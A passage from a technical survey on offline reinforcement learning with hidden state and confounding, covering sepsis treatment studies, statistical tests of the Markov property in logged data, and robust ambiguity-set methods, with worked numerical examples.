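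*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) warns that clinicians who know more than the model may get better outcomes than a learned policy with a higher estimated value. The same happens in the coin example, where the informed operator earns 0.75 per step and the learned policy earns 0.5 despite its estimate of 0.9. An agent that copied the operator's action frequencies without seeing the coin would earn only 0.55.

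### Comfort care in the record

Doctors usually withdraw vasopressors when a patient is recovering, but they may also withdraw them from a patient who is getting worse, after agreeing with the family to stop trying to prolong life. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) argues that these withdrawals mislead models trained on MIMIC-III, a widely used database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, because the training data have no label for the change in goals.

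A Decision Transformer, a type of sequence model, was trained to imitate clinicians' doses and then tested on edited records of test patients. Lactate, a substance that rises in the blood during shock, was set to 15 values from low to very high, with everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises, but the model cut its doses by about 15% at moderate to high levels and partly restored them at the extreme. A second model, which ignored past doses and penalised the values of untried actions, raised its doses by about 10%. The first model still did better on standard metrics, with a lower prediction error and a higher estimated policy value.

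Withdrawal of care is a plausible cause, but Ren and Liao only inferred it. They did not identify the patients concerned or retrain the model without them. The failing model was also an imitator, so the result does not directly test a pessimistic learner. It is also unclear what fixed the second model. Ren and Liao credit, among other things, weights equal to the inverse of each action's estimated probability. Those probabilities are estimated from the recorded state, and in the informed operator's log the weights would be the same for every action and correct nothing. The second model also had a training term that emphasised nonzero doses, which may have discouraged withdrawal directly.

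### The vasopressin study

The largest recent case is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which examines when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. The researchers learned a rule from 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it mainly on 10,217 patients from three other datasets. The rule would start vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while their clinicians started it in 31%. It would also start the drug at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37. Where treatment matched the rule, the adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

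The OVISS model did not include the source of the infection, the microbiology results or how soon doctors had removed or drained the source. *ABC's of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) adds that antibiotics and other vasopressors were missing, and warns of state aliasing because the model used 14 current variables without trends or earlier treatment decisions. *OVISS*, a review on the critical-care site The Bottom Line, lists information available at the bedside, such as heart ultrasound, the response to fluids and changes within the hour. It also notes that the learning method did not penalize actions unseen in the data. The model was therefore not a pessimistic learner, though such a penalty would not have corrected for the missing variables.

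Kalimouttou and colleagues write that early vasopressin may reflect greater vigilance and closer monitoring, which could improve outcomes. If so, the team's attentiveness is a hidden variable that accounts for part of the apparent benefit, and a computer that starts the drug earlier would not reproduce that part.

Their defence includes an E-value of 1.46, meaning that a hidden factor would have to be associated with both treatment and death by a risk ratio of at least 1.46 to account for the whole result. Murray and colleagues take this to suggest that fairly small unobserved differences could matter. The standard formula for common outcomes reproduces the 1.46 and gives about 1.27 for the upper end of the confidence interval, so a weaker factor would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

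Adding hospital-level variables left the direction of the effect unchanged in one dataset, but the odds ratio became 0.87 and its interval reached 1.01. The study also included two falsification tests, in which a real effect should be absent. The first compared deaths in odd and even hours. It is weak because a hidden factor that raises the risk of death would raise it in both. The second, more useful test evaluated a rule that always starts vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock, and showed no association with mortality. If vigilant teams started early and saved more lives, we might expect that rule to look beneficial too.

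Randomised trials avoid confounding because chance assigns the treatment. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trials of vasopressin and related drugs with a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04), and consider the OVISS benefit larger than expected. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of roughly 0.90 when death is this common. The trials also mostly tested whether to give the drug, not when. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that in one of them, VASST, with 778 patients, vasopressin did not improve survival overall, but 28-day mortality in the less severe group was 26.5% with the drug and 35.7% without it.

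*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, cites the OVISS estimate in support of earlier vasopressin but calls the best timing uncertain. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects, and they ask for randomised trials before bedside use. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. The trial is relevant to the earlier start that OVISS favours, but it does not test the learned rule. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06217562* lists the trial's completion date as 31 July 2026 and its deadline for reporting results as 31 July 2027.

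## Testing whether logged data are Markov

An analyst can check an existing log for signs that its records are not Markov, without waiting years for a randomised trial. The records are not Markov if the past still helps to predict the next record once the current record and action are known. In that case, no single transition kernel over the recorded states describes the data, and the first premise of the guarantee is false.

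### Counting in the two-route log

Write $X_t=(s_t,a_t)$ for the record and action at step $t$, and include the reward in the next record. The null hypothesis is then the Markov property itself, written as a conditional independence:

$$s_{t+1}\;\perp\;(X_0,\dots,X_{t-1})\;\mid\;X_t .$$

In the two-route log, this means the first action makes no difference to whether "go" succeeds at $o$. About 900 of the 1,000 trials of "go" succeeded, so we would expect about 90 successes among the 100 trials that followed $b$, but there were none. If the 100 failures had fallen at random among the 1,000 trials, the chance that they would all follow $b$ would be about 1 in $10^{140}$. Even 20 trials would be enough, since 18 successes after $a$ and 2 failures after $b$ would have only a 1 in 190 chance of arising at random in the same way.

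The test needs the reward in the next record here because the episode ends after "go" whether or not that action is rewarded. A test that compared only the next states would find no violation of the Markov property.

Counting works when there are few possible records. If the record contains food, exercise and blood glucose to one decimal place, almost no record occurs twice. The analyst then has to compare similar records using regression, and errors in the regression can look like an effect of the past.

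### Forward and backward regressions

The test by Shi and colleagues uses two regressions so that inaccuracy in one matters less when the other is accurate. A simple version for the two-route log multiplies two prediction errors for each trial of "go". The forward error is the outcome minus its predicted value of 0.9. The backward error is 1 if the first action was $b$ and 0 otherwise, minus the predicted probability of $b$, which is 0.1. If the past were irrelevant, the two errors would be uncorrelated and their product would average zero. In the log it averages −0.09, about 32 standard errors from zero.

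Now suppose the past is irrelevant but the forward regression wrongly predicts 0.8. The average product is still zero, because the backward error averages zero on its own. A correct forward regression would likewise compensate for a wrong backward one. If both are wrong, their errors multiply, so mistakes of 0.1 and 0.05 leave a bias of only 0.005. Statisticians call this property double robustness.

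The full test has to detect any change in the distribution of the next record, not only a change in its average. It therefore replaces the outcome by a family of waves $e^{i\mu^\top s}$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit and $\mu$ sets the wave's direction and frequency. The average of such a wave, given the current record and action, is a conditional characteristic function, and its values at all $\mu$ determine the whole conditional distribution. The forward and backward regressions estimate

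$$\varphi(\mu\mid x)=\mathbb E\big[e^{i\mu^\top s_{t+1}}\mid X_t=x\big],\qquad \psi(\nu\mid x)=\mathbb E\big[e^{i\nu^\top X_{t-1}}\mid X_t=x\big].$$

Under the null hypothesis, for every $\mu$, $\nu$ and gap $q\ge 0$,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(e^{i\mu^\top s_{t+q+1}}-\varphi(\mu\mid X_{t+q})\big)\big(e^{i\nu^\top X_{t-1}}-\psi(\nu\mid X_t)\big)\Big]=0 .$$

The gap lets the test detect delayed effects. If a corridor separated $o$ from the choice between "go" and "stop", as in the variant described earlier, the data would pass a test with $q=0$, because the record one step before the choice would be $o$ on both routes. A test with $q=1$ would compare the outcome with the first action and find the same −0.09.

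Shi and colleagues fit both regressions with random forests on two thirds of the trajectories and compute the products on the remaining third, repeating this so that each third is held out once. The test is valid under the fairly mild requirement that the mean squared error of each regression shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of transitions. With 10,000 transitions, for example, two regressions that are each off by 0.1 produce a bias of at most 0.01, which is about the size of the sampling noise.

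The backward half also requires that the logged actions depend only on the current record. Clinicians who look at trends do not act this way, so the protection may be weaker in medical logs than in theory.

### The threshold and the number of past steps

The test can't check every wave, so it draws 100 random pairs $(\mu,\nu)$ from a normal distribution and tries each with gaps from 0 to 8. Each combination gives a real and an imaginary part, for 1,800 averages in total. The test statistic is the largest absolute value among them, multiplied by the square root of the sample size. The largest of 1,800 noisy numbers is usually well away from zero, so the threshold must be high. If the scaled averages were independent with unit variance, the 5% threshold would be about 4.2, compared with 1.96 for a single average. Because they are correlated, Shi and colleagues estimate their covariance, simulate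 normal vectors with that covariance, and use the upper quantile of the simulated maxima as the threshold. They prove that the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as either the number of trajectories or their length grows.

The same test can help choose how many past steps to include in the state. A process is Markov of order $k$ if the last $k$ records and actions are enough to predict the next record. The procedure starts with $k=1$, adds one earlier step each time the test rejects, and stops at the first order it does not reject. If it rejects every order up to a limit such as 10, Shi and colleagues conclude that the process is a POMDP. For the two-route log, the test would reject order 1 but not order 2, because the order-2 state includes the first action.

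"Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data ..." applies the test to OhioT1DM, a dataset of six people with type 1 diabetes followed for eight weeks. The data give each person's average glucose, carbohydrates and exercise for each hour, and the action is the insulin dose. The p-values for orders 1 to 4 were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so at a level of 0.01 the procedure chose order 4, the first it did not reject, which corresponds to four hours of history. In data simulated from a fourth-order model fitted to these patients, with 10 to 20 trajectories of 1,344 hours, the false-alarm rate was close to its nominal level in almost all cases.

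Their second application was the Tiger problem, a standard POMDP in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and listening gives the correct side 70% of the time. No finite number of past sounds reveals the side with certainty, so the observations are not Markov at any finite order. With 50 to 200 trajectories of 20 steps, the test at the 0.1 level rejected the Markov hypothesis well over half the time in almost all settings, though less often as the tested order rose. When Shi and colleagues added the tiger's true position to the record, the false-alarm rates were again close to the nominal level in almost all cases.

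### Other tests of the same hypothesis

Chen and Hong's earlier test for time series, published in 2012, uses only a forward regression. The newer test subtracts a backward prediction, but Chen and Hong's subtracts the overall average of the past, so the bias in its statistic is as large as the error in the regression. Chen and Hong fit that regression by local polynomials, which use only nearby data points. Nearby points are scarce in high dimensions, and stacking past steps raises the dimension quickly. The fourth-order diabetes state and its action together already contain 16 numbers.

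*Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the forward and backward structure but replaces the random forests with mixture density networks, neural networks that output a whole probability distribution. The test draws samples from both networks and averages the waves over the samples. The networks train on the earlier part of a series, and the test uses the part that follows. In the paper's simulations, the random-forest test raised too many false alarms on time series. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, considers the newer p-values more reliable for this reason. He also reports that a test by Bellot and van der Schaar, which trains a single generative adversarial network, fails to control false alarms unless it has a large amount of extra unlabelled data. Shi co-authored both the random-forest and mixture-density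 tests, so an independent comparison would be useful.

His survey applies the two to the diabetes data:

| Order | p-value, random forests | p-value, mixture density networks | Estimated return of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.57 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | −56.23 |
| 6 | 0.092 | 0.421 | −60.05 |
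| 7 | 0.066 | 0.436 | −63.70 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.485 | −54.85 |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.360 | −65.08 |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.338 | −59.59 |

The random-forest p-values differ slightly from those in the original paper, probably because the test draws its waves and data splits at random. Both tests choose order 4 at the 0.05 level, but at 0.01 the network test would stop at order 2 or 3, and at 0.10 the random-forest test would go on to order 10.

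The returns support order 4 less strongly than they appear to, because they come from fitted Q-evaluation, which itself assumes a Markov state, and they rise and fall by as much as 10 between neighbouring orders. The poor result for order 1 is the clearest finding in the table.

### Choosing the order without a test

A sequence of tests at a fixed level can choose the wrong order however large the logs are, because the test of the true order still rejects by chance with probability equal to the level. At 0.05, this happens in about one log in twenty. Ye, Zhu and Zhu (2024), in *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process*, avoid this by estimating the order directly.

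They also detect violations that the statistic of Shi and colleagues can miss. That statistic averages over the current record, so violations in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose that in the two-route example $o$ came with a red or a blue light with equal probability, and that "go" was rewarded after $a$ under red but after $b$ under blue. The first action would predict the outcome perfectly under each light, but the correlation averaged over the lights would be zero for every choice of waves. Shi acknowledges that tests that average in this way cannot detect every violation, but argues that they often have more power in practice.

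Ye and colleagues square the discrepancy for each value of the record before averaging, so the discrepancies can't cancel. Let $R^{(k)}$ be the largest average squared discrepancy at order $k$, over all waves and a range of gaps. It is positive below the true order and zero from the true order upward. Since an estimate is never exactly zero, they raise each estimate to a fixed power, add a small constant $c$, and divide the result by the one for the previous order. With a power of 1, $c=0.01$, and values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0 for orders 1 to 5, the ratios for orders 2 to 5 are roughly 0.61, 0.68, 0.05 and 1, and the drop to 0.05 marks order 4 as the true order. They prove that the estimated order converges to the true one as the data grow.

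The proof assumes that a finite order exists, that the process is stationary, and that the logged actions depend on a limited number of past records. No finite order is correct in the Tiger problem, so the method would have no true order to converge to.

### A violation score

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a score between 0 and 1 for how much the past matters, which a p-value does not measure. A random forest first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear regressions then try to predict the forest's errors, one from the current step alone and the other from the current step and the two before it. The score is the fraction by which the earlier steps reduce the squared error on held-out data. The two-route log would score 1 if restricted to trials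 of "go".

Mysore tested the score on six simulated control tasks, training policies with up to three algorithms per task, for 16 combinations of task and algorithm. He then added noise with increasing autocorrelation to the recorded observations. The score rose with the autocorrelation in 7 combinations, most strongly for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with 17 observed variables (rank correlation 0.78). It fell in 8 and showed no trend in one.

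Mysore's explanation for the falls is that, in tasks with few variables, the forest learns the noise pattern and leaves nothing for the regressions to detect. The falling score may also be correct, because in tasks with small signals the record may become more Markov as the noise correlation rises. Uncorrelated noise already makes a record non-Markov, as Mysore notes, because several past readings locate the true state better than the latest one does. Strongly correlated noise that drowns out the signal, however, is itself close to a Markov process. Deciding between these explanations would require a measure of the true violation, which the noise correlation does not provide.

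A second experiment is more convincing as a use case. Mysore hid the two velocities in a pole-balancing task, leaving only positions. A policy given only the current positions earned 43 out of 500, and one also given the two previous observations earned all 500. On data from a trained policy, the test's score was 0.42 with the velocities hidden and 0 with them visible. On data from a random policy, it was only 0.002 with the velocities hidden, although the same information was missing. A low score may therefore reflect the policy that collected the data rather than a complete record. The test's false-alarm rate is also unknown.

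### One-step values against full returns

Pessimistic methods need correct values more than correct predictions of every record. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland et al., 2024) introduced the λ-discrepancy, a measure that compares values directly.

There are two ways to estimate the value of an action from data. One-step estimation, also called bootstrapping, adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next record, as Q-learning does. This treats the record as Markov. Full-return estimation averages the total reward that followed the action, without assuming this. In the two-route log, the one-step estimate for $b$ and then "go" is $0.2+0.9=1.1$. The average full return over the about 100 episodes that took those actions is 0.2.

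A standard algorithm called TD(λ) blends the two, with λ = 0 for pure one-step estimation and λ = 1 for full returns. The λ-discrepancy for a policy $\pi$ is the size of the difference between the action values at two settings,

$$\Lambda_\pi^{\lambda_1,\lambda_2}=\big\|Q_\pi^{\lambda_1}-Q_\pi^{\lambda_2}\big\| ,$$

for instance as a root mean square weighted by how often the policy meets each record and action.

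For the two-route behaviour policy, the one-step values of $a$ and $b$ are 0.7 and 0.9, while the full returns are 0.75 and 0.45, so the one-step values rank the first actions in the wrong order. The root-mean-square difference at the start is 0.15. The errors average to zero when weighted by how often the operator took each action, which is why the earlier comparison of predicted and logged returns for the whole policy showed no problem.

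Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero in every MDP. They also prove that if it is nonzero for one policy, it is nonzero for all policies except a set of measure zero, so a policy drawn at random would almost surely reveal it. This result is less reassuring for logs, because an operator's policy is not drawn at random. An operator who always takes $b$ and then "go" is in the exceptional set, since both estimates are then 0.2. Policies close to the set give small discrepancies. If the two-route operator took $b$ once in a thousand episodes, the root-mean-square difference would be about 0.016.

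Some POMDPs have zero discrepancy for every policy. In Parity Check, for example, the agent sees two colours in turn and must then choose a direction that depends on whether they match. Each observation alone has an expected return of zero under every policy, so the two estimates agree. In the experiments of Allen and colleagues, adding one bit of memory with random update rules almost always broke this symmetry and revealed a discrepancy. They also added the discrepancy to the training objective of a recurrent agent that collected its own data. This improved the final return over the same agent without it on four large partially observed tasks, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man.

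The λ-discrepancy is also zero for some harmless violations of the Markov property. The section on abstractions described merged states that have the same value under every policy but different next states. If the past helped to predict the next state, a conditional independence test would reject the Markov property for such data, but the λ-discrepancy would be zero and the pessimistic bound would be valid.

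An offline learner could make this comparison for the policy it is about to deploy by reweighting complete episodes with importance sampling. In the two-route log, that would have been enough to prevent deployment of the failing policy. In long episodes, the full-return estimate is usually too noisy to reveal a discrepancy.

### Why continuous records need assumptions

In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) consider tests of whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent given a continuous variable $Z$. They prove that if such a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are dependent given $Z$, so it does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

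The proof encodes one variable in the far digits of another. If $o$ came with a temperature reading whose eighth decimal place encoded the first action, the record would be Markov, because the reading would identify the route. A test of limited precision could not distinguish this log from one whose eighth decimal is pure noise, since no two readings are equal and the tester does not know which digits matter. Any such test that flagged the noisy log would therefore also flag the Markov one.

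The result does not apply when the conditioning variable takes only a few values, and the counting test works in that case. For continuous records, an analyst has to make some assumption, usually that similar records lead to similar futures. Shi and colleagues make an assumption of this kind when they require their regressions to converge quickly enough. Shah and Peters propose a test that also multiplies the errors of two regressions. They argue that it is easier to judge whether a regression predicts well than to guess the whole distribution of the data.

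### What a passed test leaves open

Failing to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence for it, and weakest at high orders, because each added step of history gives the regressions more inputs. At order 10 the diabetes state and action come to 40 numbers, so the test may stop rejecting because it has lost power. In the Tiger problem, the procedure is right only if it rejects ten times in a row. If each test rejected 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would reject in only 35% of logs. The tests share data, so the real figure is probably higher, but with a short log the procedure will often settle on a finite order, which is wrong.

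Including too many past steps spreads the data more thinly (see the section on histories), while including too few can make the lower bound false. A conventional significance level guards against including too many. A higher level, such as 0.2, would be better for a pessimistic learner. At that level, the random-forest test would reject all ten orders for the diabetes data, and the network test would still choose order 4.

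A hidden difference can also be harmful but hard to detect. In the earlier example of machines that break down, a difference of 0.01 per step nearly halved the value, and detecting a difference that small requires a large log.

Some violations appear only under policies that combine actions in ways the operator never did. Suppose the actions are $a$ and $b$ in the start state, and "left" and "right" at the next record. The operator always goes left after $a$ and right after $b$, and both combinations lead to G. The other two combinations lead to B, and G and B again share the record $o$. In the log, "go" always succeeds, so the earlier history doesn't help predict its outcome and the Markov tests pass. With 1,000 trials, the lower bound on its success probability is 0.957. If $b$ and "left" each gave a reward of 0.2, the learner would choose $b$, "left" and then "go". Its lower bound on the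 return would be about 1.36, but the true return would be 0.4 because "go" fails in B. The concentrability coefficient for this policy is only 2.

The warning sign in this log is in the operator's actions, not the transitions, because the choice between left and right depends on the first action. An analyst can test for this dependence separately. If the operator chose based only on the current record and gave every action some chance, every sequence of actions would eventually appear in the log. With unlimited data, the log would then show any Markov violation that could occur under a policy that sees only the record, though long sequences could be extremely rare.

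Confounded data can pass all of these checks. The informed operator's log is Markov, as shown earlier, and its λ-discrepancy for always going is zero because the one-step and full-return estimates are both 9. A persistent hidden variable, such as the severity of a patient's illness, is easier to detect because earlier records and treatments carry information about it, so a Markov test may reject. However, adding past records until the test passes does not remove the bias if the doctor also acted on something those records do not reveal.

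## Widening the ambiguity set to cover hidden states

Under aliasing, the lower bound still holds for any policy whose own kernel lies in the ambiguity set, so one remedy is to widen the set until it contains every policy's kernel. The resulting bound can be very low, and one cannot tell from the log how wide the set has to be.

### The covering condition

As before, let hidden state $z$ give an expected reward $r(z,a)$ after action $a$ and lead to the next record $o'$ with probability $K(o'\mid z,a)$. Suppose that for every record $o$ and action $a$, a set $\mathcal U_{o,a}$ contains the pair $(r(z,a),K(\cdot\mid z,a))$ for each hidden state $z$ that can produce $o$. Suppose also that the environment may pick a new member of the set at every step. For a policy $\pi$ that acts on the current record and a task of $H$ steps, set $\underline V_{H+1}=0$ and compute backwards

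$$\underline V_h(o)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid o)\,\min_{(r,p)\in\,\mathcal U_{o,a}}\Big[r+\sum_{o'}p(o')\,\underline V_{h+1}(o')\Big].$$

Then $\underline V_h(o)$ is no higher than the reward the policy can expect after any history that ends in $o$.

The proof runs backwards from the end, where both quantities are zero. Suppose the claim holds at step $h+1$. Take any history $\eta$ that ends in $o$ at step $h$, and let $b(z)$ be the probability of hidden state $z$ given that history. Because the policy sees only the record, its choice of action reveals nothing more about $z$. The next record therefore has probability $\sum_z b(z)K(o'\mid z,a)$, and

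$$Q_h^\pi(\eta,a)\;\ge\;\sum_z b(z)\Big[r(z,a)+\sum_{o'}K(o'\mid z,a)\,\underline V_{h+1}(o')\Big]\;\ge\;\min_{(r,p)\in\,\mathcal U_{o,a}}\Big[r+\sum_{o'}p(o')\,\underline V_{h+1}(o')\Big].$$

The first inequality follows from applying the claim to the longer history that ends in $o'$. The second holds because an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. Averaging over the policy's actions gives the claim at step $h$. The same argument works with discounting.

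There is no need to compute $b$, but it can differ from one visit to the next, so the environment must be free to choose again each time. If the merged states form a bisimulation, all the pairs for a given $o$ and $a$ coincide, and widening the set adds no pessimism. If the hidden states behind a record differ by at most $\delta_r$ in reward and $\delta_p$ in total variation distance, the log's average lies within those distances of each of them, so a ball of that size around the average meets the condition.

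*Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions* (2017) applies the same idea to POMDPs with a known model. It groups the hidden states by observation and adds an adversary that always picks the worst state in the group. Standard solvers can handle the resulting game because it has no hidden information. The grouping can be too coarse to be useful, but if the POMDP is small enough, applying the resulting strategy to the original model gives its exact probability of staying safe.

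### What the wider set costs

In the two-route example, both G and B can produce the record $o$, so the worst case for "go" is its reward of 0 in B.

| Policy | True value | Lower bound from the covering set |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, then go | 1.0 | 0 |
| $a$, then stop | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $b$, then go | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $b$, then stop | 0.7 | 0.7 |

All four bounds hold. The robust choice is $b$ and then "stop", which earns exactly its bound of 0.7. That is 0.3 less than the best policy earns and slightly less than the operator's average of 0.72, so a valid bound does not guarantee an improvement over current practice. The loss arises because the ambiguity set allows the hidden state at $o$ to be B even after $a$, which never happens. An agent that remembered taking $a$ could rule out B, but a set of kernels over $o$ alone cannot represent this dependence on the earlier action.

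Some of this pessimism is avoidable. The hidden state is already fixed when the agent acts, so the same weights $b(z)$ apply to every action, and an $s$-rectangular set can enforce this. In the problem of Singh and colleagues, each action earns $R$ in one hidden state and $-R$ in the other. If the weights can differ between actions, every policy has a worst case of $-R$ per step, or $-10R$ in total at $\gamma=0.9$. With shared weights, a policy that flips a coin has a worst case of 0, which is also its true value.

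### Robust aggregation

*RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) uses this kind of adversary to plan in MDPs with too many states to treat individually. An analyst groups the detailed states, and for each group and action an adversary chooses how much weight each state in the group receives. The adversary can only weight detailed states recorded in the data, so the method suits representations that merge states the sensors can tell apart. Kallus and Zhou point out that it relies on full-information samples, which a log with hidden variables does not contain.

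A parameter $\omega$ limits the adversary by capping the sum of absolute differences between the chosen weights and some reference weights. At $\omega=0$ the weights are fixed, as in ordinary aggregation, and at $\omega=2$ any weights are allowed. The adversary does best by moving up to $\omega/2$ of the weight onto the worst state, taking it from the best states first. If three equally weighted states have values 0, 0.5 and 1, then $\omega=0.5$ lets the adversary move a quarter of the total weight from the best state to the worst, which lowers the group's value from 0.5 to 0.25.

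Petrik and Subramanian prove that the robust return of a policy is a lower bound on its true return if the permitted weights include the proportions in which that policy visits the states of each group. A model averaged with the policy's own visit frequencies has the correct return, a fact that also underlies the abstract reward processes of Chaudhari and colleagues. Since the adversary could choose that model, the minimum cannot exceed the true return.

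If the reference is an unlimited two-route log, G has weight 0.9 and the worst case for "go" is $0.9-\omega/2$. At $\omega=0.5$ the learner still picks $b$ and then "go", with a lower bound of 0.85 when the actual return is 0.2. When $\omega$ exceeds 0.8, it switches to "stop", and its bound of 0.7 is correct. The bound for $b$ and then "go" remains false until $\omega$ reaches 1.8. A set that does not cover every policy can therefore be enough, provided it is wide enough to stop the learner from choosing policies whose bounds are false. However, the log provides no basis for choosing $\omega=1$ over $\omega=0.5$.

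The main theorem concerns the loss from planning. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that takes one action per group, $\tilde\pi$ the policy that the method finds at $\omega=2$, and $\varepsilon$ the smallest error with which a function that is constant on groups can match the value of $\pi^*$. With $\rho$ for the true return,

$$\rho(\pi^*)-\rho(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad\frac{4\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

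for ordinary aggregation with fixed weights. The improvement is a factor of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the robust limit is 2 and the ordinary one is 396, although no policy can earn more than 100.

The lower bound explains the difference. The robust return of $\tilde\pi$ is at most its true return and at least the robust return of $\pi^*$, so the loss is at most the amount by which the method undervalues $\pi^*$. Ordinary aggregation can also overvalue bad policies and choose one of them, and those errors cause the extra factor.

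The theorem assumes full samples of the original MDP and ignores sampling error. It is also uninformative when merged states differ a lot. In the two-route example, $\pi^*$ takes $a$ and then "go", which is worth 1 in G and 0 in B, so $\varepsilon$ is one half. In the reviews NIPS published for *RAAM*, an anonymous reviewer objected that comparing $\tilde\pi$ only with policies restricted to one action per group may make the result trivial for a bad grouping. The authors replied that this restriction causes a separate loss, which other aggregation methods share.

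Petrik and Subramanian also looked for conditions that would justify a smaller set. An upper limit on how often any policy visits each state is not enough, because a policy that seldom reaches a group can stay within the limit and still make all its visits to the group's worst state. There must also be a lower limit, or some other reason why the proportions of visits to the states within a group stay similar across policies.

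Their experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum with $\gamma=0.99$ and a 40 × 40 grid of groups, with about nine sampled states in each group. Both methods solved the ordinary task. The researchers then added a reward that only a poor policy could collect, by letting the pendulum tilt almost all the way over. As this reward grew, the robust method's return was more stable than that of ordinary aggregation. One update of all values took 8.8 milliseconds with the robust method at $\omega=2$ and 8.7 with ordinary aggregation. The experiment measured returns and computing time, not the gap between the lower bound and the return. One reviewer found the comparison somewhat unfair because it tested a perturbed reward rather than aggregation error itself.

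### Limits on what the operator knew

When the operator saw the hidden coin, one kernel describes every policy that depends only on the record, so the ambiguity set needs to contain only that kernel. The covering condition would be far too cautious here, because it would give "go" a value of 0 when its true success rate is 0.5.

Sensitivity models start from the log's own kernel and limit how far the hidden variable could have shifted the operator's choices. Some limit is necessary, because the log cannot identify a policy's value under arbitrary confounding, as *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) notes. The version that both Kallus and Zhou and Bruns-Smith and Zhou use, the marginal sensitivity model, compares the odds of an action with and without knowledge of the hidden variable $u$:

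$$\frac1\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{\pi_D(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_D(a\mid s,u)\big)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_D(a\mid s)\big)}\;\le\;\Lambda .$$

$\Lambda=1$ means that the hidden variable had no influence. To recover the true kernel, one would weight each logged outcome by $W=\pi_D(a\mid s)/\pi_D(a\mid s,u)$. The log does not contain $u$, but $W$ must average 1 and lie between

$$\pi_D(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\pi_D(a\mid s)}{\Lambda}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi_D(a\mid s)+\Lambda\big(1-\pi_D(a\mid s)\big).$$

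Every choice of weights within these limits gives a candidate kernel, and together the candidates form the ambiguity set.

The informed operator chose "go" half the time overall, at odds of 1, and 90% of the time in the good state, at odds of 9, so the correct value is $\Lambda=9$ and the weights range from 0.56 to 5. Failures are 10% of the logged trials, and a weight of 5 raises their share to one half, which gives the true success rate of 0.5. At $\Lambda=3$ the largest weight is 2, so failures make up at most 20% and the bound is 0.8, which is false because it exceeds the true rate. The table shows results for other values of $\Lambda$ with an unlimited log. "Wait" always earns 0.6.

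| $\Lambda$ | Lower bound for "go" | Learner's choice | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | go | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.80 | go | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.60 | tie | 0.5 or 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.50 | wait | 0.6 |
| no limit | 0.45 | wait | 0.6 |

The last row needs no assumption about the operator. "Go" succeeded on 45% of all steps, and in the worst case it would have failed on every step where the operator waited, which gives a floor of 0.45. This floor is useful only for common actions. If the operator had chosen "go" on 4% of steps with the same success rate, the floor would be below 0.04.

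A correct $\Lambda$ makes the bound valid, but it does not always lead to the right decision. In the earlier example of patients whose severe illness the records omit, doctors treated 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the others, so $\Lambda$ is again 9. The lower bounds on survival are 35% with treatment and 46% without, so a robust learner would withhold the treatment, although the true rates are 75% and 55%. The bounds are valid but loose because the model allows the hidden variable to determine survival exactly, whereas severity only changes the probability of survival. The upper bounds are 79% with treatment and 91% without, so the two ranges overlap and the logged data are not enough to tell whether treatment is better.

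### Fresh and persistent confounders

Bruns-Smith and Zhou assume memoryless confounding, with a fresh hidden variable at each step, which *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) classes as the Markov case of confounded POMDPs. The limits on $W$ then apply separately to each state and action, so the ambiguity set is $(s,a)$-rectangular and the worst-case value solves the robust Bellman equation. The bound is exact with two actions but can be too low with more, because the worst cases for different actions may not be possible at the same time.

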